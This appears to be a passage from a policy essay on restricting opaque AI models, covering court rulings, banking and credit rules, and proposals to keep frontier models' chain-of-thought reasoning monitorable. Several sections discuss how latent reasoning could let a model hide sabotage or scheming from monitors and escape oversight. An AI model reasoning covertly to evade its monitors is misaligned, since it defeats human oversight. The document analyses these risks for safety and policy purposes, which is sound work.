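In Britain, a House of Lords committee came closer to recommending a restricted-model mandate in *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018. The committee recommended that regulators have the power to insist on more transparent forms of AI for some safety-critical uses, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". It also said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. For deep neural networks, it said, this might mean delaying some uses until alternatives were found.

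The proposed power over safety-critical systems is stronger than Rudin's conditional ban, which would not require anyone to give up accuracy. The proposed bar on unexplained decisions is weaker in one respect, because it would lift once someone invented a good enough way to explain a network, whereas Rudin would still prefer a model that needs no separate explanation. The committee did not define a "full and satisfactory" explanation, so a regulator could have read the bar as excluding nearly every network or hardly any.

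Witnesses had given the committee other options. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh suggested an outcome rule that would license critical systems if they passed standardised tests, whatever mechanism they used. Chris Reed, a law professor, distinguished between explaining in advance how a system will decide and finding out afterwards how it decided by testing it in the same circumstances. He thought that society could often accept the second kind of transparency if the benefits were large and people were compensated for losses, but that more was needed where fundamental rights were at stake.

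In *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), the UK government warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI and deny patients an important part of their care. The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would depend on deep learning. It preferred methods that reduce the black-box problem, such as counterfactuals and estimates of how much weight an algorithm gives each input. Rudin distrusts these kinds of explanation.

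The Lords debated the committee's report that November (Parallel Parliament, 2018), but regulators did not get a general power to require transparent models. In 2020 the data-protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute issued non-binding guidance that advises organisations to consider the risks carefully before choosing a black box, and to add explanation tools if they choose one. Parliament has since loosened the rules on automation with a 2025 Act that lets organisations make significant decisions about people by machine alone in more circumstances. Some peers still want a cross-sector AI law. In a debate on 4 June 2026, one of them supported a bill to create one and proposed a committee of both houses to take evidence on it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

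### France: algorithms that revise their own rules

Two courts have gone further than these committees by excluding a kind of system. The French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, did so in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. The law under review allowed public authorities to make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The law's challengers argued that officials would be giving up their power to judge each case, and that a self-learning algorithm would apply rules that nobody had set in advance or published.

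The Council upheld the law, but only after interpreting it narrowly. An authority may use an algorithm in this way because the algorithm applies rules and criteria the authority has already defined, so the authority keeps its power. The law also requires the authority to tell people that an algorithm made the decision and to describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. People can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying solely on the algorithm, and they can go to court. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as a person's health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

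The exclusion comes from the authority's further duty to have enough control over the algorithm, and over any changes to it, to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it handled their case. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for such a decision.

That sentence's wording limits the ruling in three ways. The ruling covers only individual decisions by public authorities, so it does not bind the lender. It applies only when a decision rests on the algorithm alone, so an official may still consult a self-revising system. It also rules out revision only without control and validation, so an authority could retrain a model every month if an official checked and approved each new version.

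A neural network that stays fixed after training does not revise its rules, so the Council's stated exclusion does not cover it. But the duty to explain still applies, and an authority might struggle to explain in detail how millions of parameters led to one refusal. The condition on secrets would also prevent a French authority from basing decisions solely on a tool like COMPAS if its owner refused to describe how it works, even if the tool were simple.

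Later cases have not overturned the exclusion. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses a case in which a students' union sought access to the algorithms that universities use to sort applications. The Conseil required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and to say how far they had used an algorithm, but it did not restrict the kind of algorithm. In 2023, when reviewing a law that allowed algorithms to analyse video from security cameras, the Conseil listed the 2018 decision among its precedents on algorithms.

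### The European Union: self-learning systems in passenger screening

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) on 21 June 2022. A Belgian human-rights organisation had challenged the collection of airline passengers' booking records under an EU directive. Police units compare the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out passengers not already known to the police who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

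The Court excluded self-learning systems mainly because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that a machine changes as it goes are not determined in advance. The directive therefore rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process, particularly the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The Court also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the person who must review the match before the authorities act on it has little to check. This review matters because at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy in court, since it would be hard to show that the program had discriminated.

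This ruling, too, is narrower than it appears. It interprets one directive on passenger records, and it excludes systems that change themselves without human review. That wording does not cover a network that engineers train, check and then freeze. The argument about opacity would also apply to a frozen network, because freezing the parameters does not make them easier to read. A passenger could use that argument to challenge such a system, but the Court has not decided that question.

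Both courts chose a boundary that is about as easy to enforce as the aviation rule that a model must stop learning before approval. But it is an odd boundary for anyone worried about hidden behaviour. It excludes a points score that updates its own points each night, even though anyone could read the new points in the morning, and its wording allows a fixed network that contains a backdoor.

### Banks' own models

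Banking supervisors have restricted models for a different reason. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Since the 2000s many banks have used their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and a model that makes loans look safer lets the bank operate with less. In December 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, limited banks' use of their own models in its final Basel III reforms.

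The committee withdrew internal models completely for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and failed computer systems, and for shares a bank holds as investments. For loans to other banks and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, it withdrew only the advanced approach. A bank may still estimate how likely the borrower is to default, but the rules set how much of the loan it must assume it would lose in a default.

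These limits apply where the committee thought that banks could not model the risk robustly, usually because they have too little data. If one large company in 1,000 defaults each year and a bank lends to 200 large companies, it will see about one default every five years. No model, simple or complex, can learn much from that. The committee was also concerned that different banks' models gave very different results for similar risks. Because the rules restrict readable models too, they are a precedent for excluding models that nobody can verify rather than for requiring readability.

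Where internal models remain, the reforms limit how much a bank can gain from them. Once the rule is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, that raises its requirement from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, even if nobody finds the fault.

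In September 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, applied these ideas to AI in *Managing explanations*, a paper on how supervisors should treat models that banks cannot fully explain. The paper notes that popular explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, which supports Rudin's complaint, but it does not recommend requiring interpretable models everywhere. Its non-binding suggestions include letting banks use a complex model that performs better if they assess the risks properly and add safeguards. For calculating capital, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk or apply an output floor.

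A floor on capital requirements has no obvious equivalent in decisions about individual applicants. The floor works because the dangerous error is setting capital too low, and supervisors have a standard formula to fall back on. A lender's model can harm people either by refusing good borrowers or by approving people who cannot repay, and limiting one error does not limit the other.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

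A US lending rule could exclude some models without mentioning them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, rejected applicants are entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

The points score makes it easy to explain a refusal. If an applicant loses most points for heavy use of revolving credit and for new accounts, those are the reasons. With the network, the lender needs a separate program to estimate which facts counted most, and the estimate may be wrong. The applicant might then spend a year paying down a card when the real obstacle was the age of the accounts.

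The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces the rule for many lenders, stated in Circular 2022-03 of May 2022 that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations approximate the model, and that lenders relying on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

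On that reading, the duty to give reasons in effect restricts model classes conditionally, because a lender must either use a readable model or be able to prove that its explanations are accurate. But the circular is a weak basis for such a restriction today. It was guidance rather than a binding regulation, and in May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a wider retreat from making policy through guidance. Lenders therefore have little reason to expect the Bureau to enforce the circular's stricter reading. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B, and an applicant can still sue a lender that gives false or empty reasons.

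### Explanation without a list of permitted models

The EU AI Act also relies on explanation, although it regulates many more uses. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and apply that output appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's characteristics, including its accuracy, its limitations and when it may cause harm. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

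Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision has the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit, but not critical infrastructure.

None of these articles names a permitted or forbidden kind of model. The lender could use its network if loan officers received proper instructions and could overrule it, and if refused applicants got an adequate explanation. The lender might satisfy Article 86 by telling an applicant that the network's risk estimate was decisive and that the applicant's debts were the main factor. Rudin's supporters would object that nobody could be sure the debts were the main factor.

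Rudin made the same complaint about the EU's earlier data-protection law, the GDPR, writing that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice has since partly answered this question. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

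The word "actually" rules out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. But the Court's example is a counterfactual, which a lender can compute for a network by changing the inputs and running it again. A counterfactual can be true and still reveal very little about how the network works. European law therefore requires a more faithful explanation than Rudin feared, but much less than a readable model.

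### Whether people are any easier to read

All these rules set a higher standard for machines than for the people they replace. Some of the Lords committee's witnesses thought this unrealistic, since human decisions can also seem illogical or impossible to understand. Several philosophers have developed this objection.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London uses the history of medicine to argue that regulators should insist on evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. They were right to do so because experience and trials had shown that these drugs help, but plausible theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to use treatments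 that did not work. London also argues that preferring interpretable models could harm patients' health if those models are less accurate.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that algorithms should have to give roughly the kind of reasons that people give, and that demanding a view of the algorithms' inner workings sets a double standard. A judge explains a sentence by citing reasons, and nobody asks for a description of the judge's neurons. Those reasons may not even be the real causes of the decision. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the quality of the fabric.

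Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend a double standard for people and algorithms in some situations. There are good reasons for one. People have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong, and can often tell when a judge is tired, prejudiced or in a hurry. They have no similar experience to help them notice that a network is relying on the word "portable" in an x-ray. A fault in a widely used model also affects everyone it scores in the same way, while a biased loan officer affects the applicants at one branch, who can try another. A court can also question an official under oath, compare the answers with other decisions and punish a lie.

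The objection is strongest against the Lords committee's suggestion that regulators might sacrifice accuracy for transparency, because patients or borrowers would then get less accurate decisions for the sake of a standard that no human meets. It has little force against Rudin's conditional ban, which compares a black box with a readable model that performs equally well. The fact that judges are hard to read is no reason to choose the unreadable model. London's argument from aspirin does not apply there either, since a doctor with two equally effective drugs would have good reason to choose the one whose side effects were easier to foresee.

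## Proposals to ban, cap or disclose hidden reasoning in frontier models

Rudin's mandate would not cover chatbots. Proposals for frontier language models would allow networks that nobody can read, but aim to keep the models' longer reasoning in text that a monitor can follow. The proposals range from asking developers to take monitorability into account to having them promise never to train certain architectures.

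### Requests to developers

In July 2025, 41 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged AI companies to preserve the chain of thought as a safety tool. They wrote as individuals, not for their employers. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), notes that models often write out their steps even on tasks that do not require it. Further training can remove this habit, so it is weaker protection than the need to write out steps on hard tasks. Latent reasoning would remove that need too.

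They ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in the safety document released with a model, and use the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. They suggest only that developers of an architecture without a readable chain of thought "might consider whether to proceed" and record the decision if they deploy the model.

The wording is mild partly because architecture is only one of four threats they identify. Heavier reinforcement learning could make the reasoning text drift away from ordinary language. Developers could also make it less reliable directly, by rewarding reasoning that looks good, or indirectly, by rewarding final answers that the same network produces. A ban on latent reasoning would not address those three threats.

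Korbak and colleagues also warn against firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought exactly as it is. Directly correcting a model's reasoning in training might improve its behaviour, and a company that had promised never to do this would lose the benefit. The warning applies less to a promise about architecture, since a developer who keeps the reasoning in text can still choose to correct it in training.

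The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, went slightly further in January 2026. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers as they now learn from its text. The brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, and gives the example of a company turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but much harder to follow.

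That example is easy. Developers are interested in recurrence because it may improve results or lower costs, so all else is rarely equal. The brief doesn't specify how large a gain would justify the loss.

After the first report about Astra, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if it was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). But neither the researchers' appeal nor the Forum's brief sets a limit specific enough to show that a company has broken it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, is no more definite, urging researchers to preserve monitorability "as long as possible". Many people in the field shared the expectation Adler described, but nobody had settled whether a few loops would violate it.

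### Disclosure that outsiders can check

On 10 September 2026, nine days after the first Astra report, Redwood Research asked companies for information that would let outsiders judge such cases. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) has three parts.

- Companies would regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and a third party would verify the reports. Redwood Research suggests using opaque serial depth, perhaps stated as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Companies should ideally also say whether their agents exchange internal numbers or store shared memories in that form.
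- They would share their evidence on how monitorable their models are, and how this varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish what they found, leaving out trade secrets. This might happen every six months, and also after a new method greatly increased the depth.
- Each company would publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies them, what evidence would convince it that one of them is harmless, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Companies would also indicate how much research effort they put into such designs.

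The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Redwood Research wants prototypes included so that public knowledge keeps up with research on new designs. A company also loses less by abandoning an architecture at the prototype stage than after building a product on it.

The verifier would not necessarily see the designs. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough if staff could also report false statements to the verifier. This would protect trade secrets, but it depends on employees feeling free to speak. That is hard for outsiders to judge, as the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn shows.

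Reporting a model's depth might also fail to address Greenblatt's worry that OpenAI could simply raise Astra's number of loops. Under the definition Sheffield and colleagues use, a model that can use 32 loops but is meant to run with two would count as shallow. The published policy could address this by stating when, and on what evidence, the company would allow more loops.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to news reports about the technical methods behind frontier models. He argued that such disclosures help capabilities spread, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify them. His objection would apply much less to publishing a ratio of depths than to publishing a design. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would mean sharing some intellectual property, but considers the public interest strong enough to justify this.

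### An outcome rule for internal use

Disclosure would not stop a company from training or using any model. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), a LessWrong post, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposes a limit that would. The limit depends on what a model can do without being caught, regardless of how it is built.

1. When companies argue that the risk from their models is acceptable, they rely above all on the claim that the models could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors noticing.
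2. That claim depends heavily on the chain of thought, because current models struggle to do such sabotage without writing about the details.
3. Latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it would make sabotage easier to hide. The same goes for training that targets the chain of thought.
4. People who defend either practice mostly say that monitoring will still work, for example because researchers will learn to read a model's internal states. If they are right, tests can show it.

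He concludes that companies should agree to use a model internally only if it could not complete serious sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any method of reading internal states that the company uses in practice. The tests would measure whether the model could escape notice, not whether it is inclined to try. He would start with something short of a full ban, such as a joint statement by the companies, a call for legislation or an agreement on some form of transparency.

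Hubinger's rule and an architecture rule would permit different models. A deeply recurrent model could pass Hubinger's test if the company had good enough tools for reading its internal states, while an ordinary transformer with no loops could fail if it became capable enough to work without writing out its reasoning. One commenter liked the proposal because it would require monitoring to keep up with larger models, which can do more between tokens even if nobody changes the architecture or trains on the chain of thought.

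Hubinger also argues that the rule would never block progress permanently, because a company whose model failed could improve its monitoring until the model passed. If adding latent reasoning or training on the chain of thought had caused the failure, the company could undo that change.

### The case for deciding before training

The first commenter to reply thought the proposal reasonable and tentatively preferred it to no commitment. But they argued that a promise not to train latent-reasoning models would work better while companies are competing at the frontier.

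The main objection is that nobody could apply Hubinger's test until the company had spent heavily on the model, its staff had worked on it for months, and everyone wanted to use it. The results would be open to argument, particularly over how hard testers should push the model to show its abilities. The commenter expected the same dispute over every new model, with the decision always biased towards deployment. Undoing a change of architecture means repeating the training run, so companies would probably choose a cheap partial repair and then argue about whether it had worked.

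OpenAI's decision to release Astra despite its reduced monitorability lends this some support. But the company had not agreed to any pass mark beforehand, so the episode did not test Hubinger's rule. A fixed threshold might have made the decision harder to dispute.

The commenter next objects that tests cannot settle the matter. Testers can look only for behaviours they have thought of, whereas a chain of thought can reveal things nobody was looking for, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. A model with little readable reasoning might pass every test and still leave much less evidence when something unexpected happened. The commenter also mentions an argument that latent reasoning makes scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims) more likely. This would undermine the claim that latent reasoning is harmful only because it helps to hide sabotage.

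Another participant questioned whether companies could still rely on their monitoring, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently failed to stop serious incidents. If monitoring works less well in daily use than in tests, Hubinger's rule would allow models it is meant to exclude.

Hubinger answered that it is easier to get a company to drop a new architecture once there is clear evidence, and not just a prediction, that the architecture harms monitoring.

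The commenter agreed that evidence helps, but doubted that it would arrive in time. The evidence might be impossible to get before the model is trained and could be weak even afterwards, because a new architecture might affect how fast unwritten reasoning improves without causing an immediate jump.

Suppose the first looped model and its ordinary rival can each solve, without writing out their reasoning, problems that take a person four minutes. If this time doubles with each generation of ordinary models and triples with each generation of looped ones, the next models reach eight and 12 minutes. A company could easily attribute that gap to better training data. Two generations later the figures are 32 and 108 minutes and the gap is obvious, but the company has already built its training methods and products around loops. The commenter concluded that the best time to object is before companies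 invest heavily, while political interest is high.

The long dispute over how much of Astra's lost monitorability came from its architecture supports the commenter's view that clear evidence may come late. But it doesn't show that the architecture was to blame, and a company that renounced a harmless design would give up the design's benefits for nothing.

The commenter then asked whether companies could make both commitments. Ruling out certain architectures in advance would let them avoid the hardest arguments over test results and give researchers more time to learn to read internal states. The outcome rule would still cover ordinary models that had become too good at hidden reasoning. But making both commitments would also forbid a deeply recurrent model that its developer could monitor well, even though Hubinger's rule was designed to allow such a model.

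As a softer alternative to a pass mark, the commenter suggested that companies publish how monitorable their internal models are, with a third party vouching for the methods. Companies would then have less reason to game the results, and could include tests too experimental to determine whether a model passes. The suggestion resembles the second part of Redwood Research's proposal.

The table shows how the main proposals, from mildest to strictest, would apply to a developer who wants to run a 60-layer model 32 times for each token.

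| Proposal | Who holds it | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh monitorability and record the decision | Korbak and colleagues | Train and deploy the model, with an explanation |
| Prefer written reasoning, all else equal | Frontier Model Forum | Go ahead if the gains seem large enough |
| Disclose depth and evidence to outsiders | Redwood Research | Go ahead, but report the model even if it remains a prototype |
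| Limit undetected sabotage | Hubinger | Train it, but use it only if monitoring would catch serious sabotage |
| Rule out latent-reasoning architectures | The first commenter to reply to Hubinger | Not train it, if 32 loops count as latent reasoning |

### Where a cap on depth would have to go

The doubt in the last row is serious. A participant in the same discussion argued that a ban is feasible because there is a precise mathematical way to define architectures that allow an unlimited run of hidden steps. But a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops has a limited run, so a ban based on that definition would allow 32 loops, or 1,000. A commitment to restrict loops would need to set a numerical limit.

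One candidate definition, from Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger, is that a model relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 operations bypasses readable words. By his count, one pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400 operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks limits of this sort are far too loose. Experts in circuit complexity, which studies how much a computation of a given size and depth can do, told him that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, which reports both views, roughly estimates that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to work out a reliable way of escaping oversight without writing anything down, but that ten or 20 times GPT-4's depth might be enough.

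If that guess is right, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would leave a margin of safety and, by Pachocki's account, still permit Astra. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said he isn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but that a slide towards a large number of loops seems "super bad". OpenAI and some of the people alarmed by the Astra report might therefore be able to agree on a cap near the present level. But the guess is a weak basis for a binding cap, and companies would first have to agree on a reference model whose depth outsiders could calculate.

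### OpenAI's view of its own safeguard

OpenAI's researchers defended limited looping as compatible with legible reasoning. Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, went further and wrote that the day a leading laboratory trains a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale would be "one of the darkest" of the current AI era. He said that this was not that day, and that he would love laboratories to commit to never training such a model at full scale. If Astra does use loops, he must have meant a model with more than a few, which is another reason a commitment would need to specify how many loops are allowed.

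OpenAI does not expect chain-of-thought monitoring to be enough for long. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says that its ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Two of the causes he gives are the growth in control and in unwritten ability that the tests of Astra showed, and he credits the second to better early training. He adds that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of that activity, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning itself.

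A ban on recurrence would not directly address any of these. Pachocki hopes to improve the chain of thought and combine it with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal numbers. He also wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. This is closer to Hubinger's position than to an architecture rule, because a developer would have to show that it could monitor a model but would be free to choose how.

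His colleagues disagree about how much the chain of thought is worth protecting. Mowshowitz (2026) collects their public exchanges in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. Achiam called the chain of thought too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop and opposed making its legibility a principle. He said that coordinating the whole industry around such a brittle technique was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the eventual failure of a useful safeguard is no reason to break it early, particularly without a replacement.

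An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed with Achiam that the text will stop being reliable. Roon argued that the ability to monitor a model by some means must survive, and that within a year monitors that read internal states could match or beat those that read text. Roon stressed that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment team. Greenblatt doubted that methods for reading internal states would be strong enough by then. He said they might overtake the chain of thought within a year, but only because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value.

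Shavit's argument about timing is stronger than Achiam's. Achiam's point is a good reason to fund other methods, but it doesn't show that companies should give up the one they have before the others work. It is also a reason not to ban latent reasoning permanently, since a ban could outlast its purpose if researchers learn to read internal states reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's preference would no longer apply at that point.

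OpenAI has made one promise that resembles a limit. Astra's system card states that the company will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The card doesn't specify the limit. Mowshowitz argues that the promise is too vague to influence competitors, and that OpenAI should state the promise more prominently and name the limit.

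### The fear of a race

Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent it sets. If OpenAI makes recurrence respectable, they said, other companies may adopt it and go further, until nobody can follow what the models are doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raised this concern with Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Kokotajlo added that the standard would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

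OpenAI's staff also fear a race, but they worry that a false alarm about Astra might start one. Both fears support the same remedy, because verified figures would show whether a company had gone too far.

Companies have commercial reasons to go further. Loops can save computing power, and Kahn notes that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by training their own models on the text. But Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, as models become more capable and could do more damage if they misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks careless developers would eventually hit the same bottleneck, because few people would want to use a system that had become unreliable and impossible to monitor, but he worries that this might not happen soon enough.

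*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written by Delaney, Guest and Araujo in 2025 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer has reason to fear that the others won't. The paper considers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. For instance, a government could require a monitorable chain of thought in sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without one. If strict national rules drove development abroad, countries would need an international agreement.

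The choice depends on what they call the monitorability tax, or what a developer gives up by keeping its models monitorable. Developers might keep a voluntary promise if the tax is small, but a large tax would reward whoever broke it. Nobody knows how large the tax will be. The team informally surveyed technical AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that latent reasoning would be about ten times as efficient by the time AI matches people in general ability, though their estimates varied enormously. At that ratio, a company that kept its promise would need ten times the computing power of a rival that broke it.

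An agreement that held only for a while could also backfire. Companies might build up computing power in the meantime, then use all of it on the forbidden architectures as soon as the agreement collapsed. The resulting jump in capability could be more dangerous than a gradual change. But a few extra years of readable reasoning would give researchers time to study the models and develop other ways to monitor them.

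Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that make sense whatever the tax turns out to be, which do not include an immediate ban. They want developers to improve their tests of monitorability and publish the results, governments to prepare ways to verify compliance with a future rule, and outside researchers to work on monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures in case the current ones are replaced.

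Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly given personal views rather than company positions. Nanda called it "total bullshit" to say that the chain of thought no longer matters because it is already useless or because other methods will replace it. Hubinger prefers an outcome rule, and both he and Nanda signed the 2025 appeal. Anthropic and Google are also associated with the Frontier Model Forum's preference for written reasoning, since they helped found the Forum, but that preference holds only "all else equal", so each company can decide when a gain is large enough to justify departing from it.

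According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained on its models' chains of thought, which can make the text less trustworthy. A pact that covers only architecture would not prevent this, because a company could make the same mistake while fully keeping a promise to avoid recurrent architectures.

In September 2026, supporters of a binding limit were still calling for one. Dean Ball, a policy specialist who had joined OpenAI, wanted legislation under which independent experts would scrutinise companies' architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. He complained that people were instead settling technical questions on social media with almost no reliable information. Mowshowitz agreed that law would be the best solution, but he saw no government body yet able to do the work and little progress towards creating one, so he wanted companies to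 start by making public commitments.

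## What restricted models cost in accuracy and capability

How much accuracy and capability we lose under a mandate depends on the task. The loss is small for decisions based on tables of facts about people, where a permitted model generally works about as well as a forbidden one. It is large for writing software, because no permitted model can do the job.

### Three rules for predicting rearrest

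The best-known evidence that readable models can match the accuracy of less restricted ones comes from Broward County, Florida. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) present CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. They ran it on the records of 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score. The resulting list, which Rudin compares with COMPAS, predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

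Rule lists were fitted to nine-tenths of the records and tested on the rest, ten times over. On average they were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Eight other methods, including random forests, did not differ significantly in accuracy from either.

None of these results is impressive. About 46% of the people faced a new charge within two years, so a rule that always predicted "no arrest" would have been right 54% of the time.

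The comparison also supports a mandate less strongly than it seems to. COMPAS was designed by hand, so beating it does not show that a short list can match the best machine learning. The eight other methods are a better test, but they had only 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, which leaves few subtle patterns to find. The result is good evidence that Florida's courts did not need COMPAS, but it does not show how a complex model would do with richer records.

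CORELS could help with the hardest part of a conditional ban, showing that no readable model is good enough. It proves that no other rule list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data, where the score combines errors with a penalty for each rule. In this experiment, an extra rule had to reduce error by at least half a percentage point to be included. The program generally found the best list in seconds and finished the proof in about ten minutes. A lender could use such a proof to rule out short rule lists, but it would have to check points scores and every other kind of readable model separately.

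### Why a simple model often exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a general reason to expect results like the one in Florida. In the film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of these models:

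Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in the class with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that people are willing to ignore. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in the Rashomon set.

A large Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one, is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose a class includes ten million simple models, spread randomly through it. If one model in a million belongs to the Rashomon set, about ten simple models should be in it, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000. If only one model in a billion belongs, the chance that the set contains a simple model falls to about 1%. Real simple models are not a random sample, so the proofs by Semenova and colleagues rely instead on assumptions about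 how closely simple functions can approximate complex ones.

The ratio is hard to measure directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a shortcut. An analyst fits several standard models, such as a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. The Florida data pass this test easily. A regulator could ask a lender to run the test before deciding how hard the lender must look for an alternative to its network.

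The argument does not show that the set is usually large, and even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. A 2023 follow-up, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues), argues that the set tends to be larger when outcomes are noisy. Loan default and rearrest are therefore promising cases for simple models, since they depend partly on events nobody can foresee. Recognising tumours is less promising, because a scan may contain nearly all the information needed for the right answer.

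### The gap in recent benchmarks

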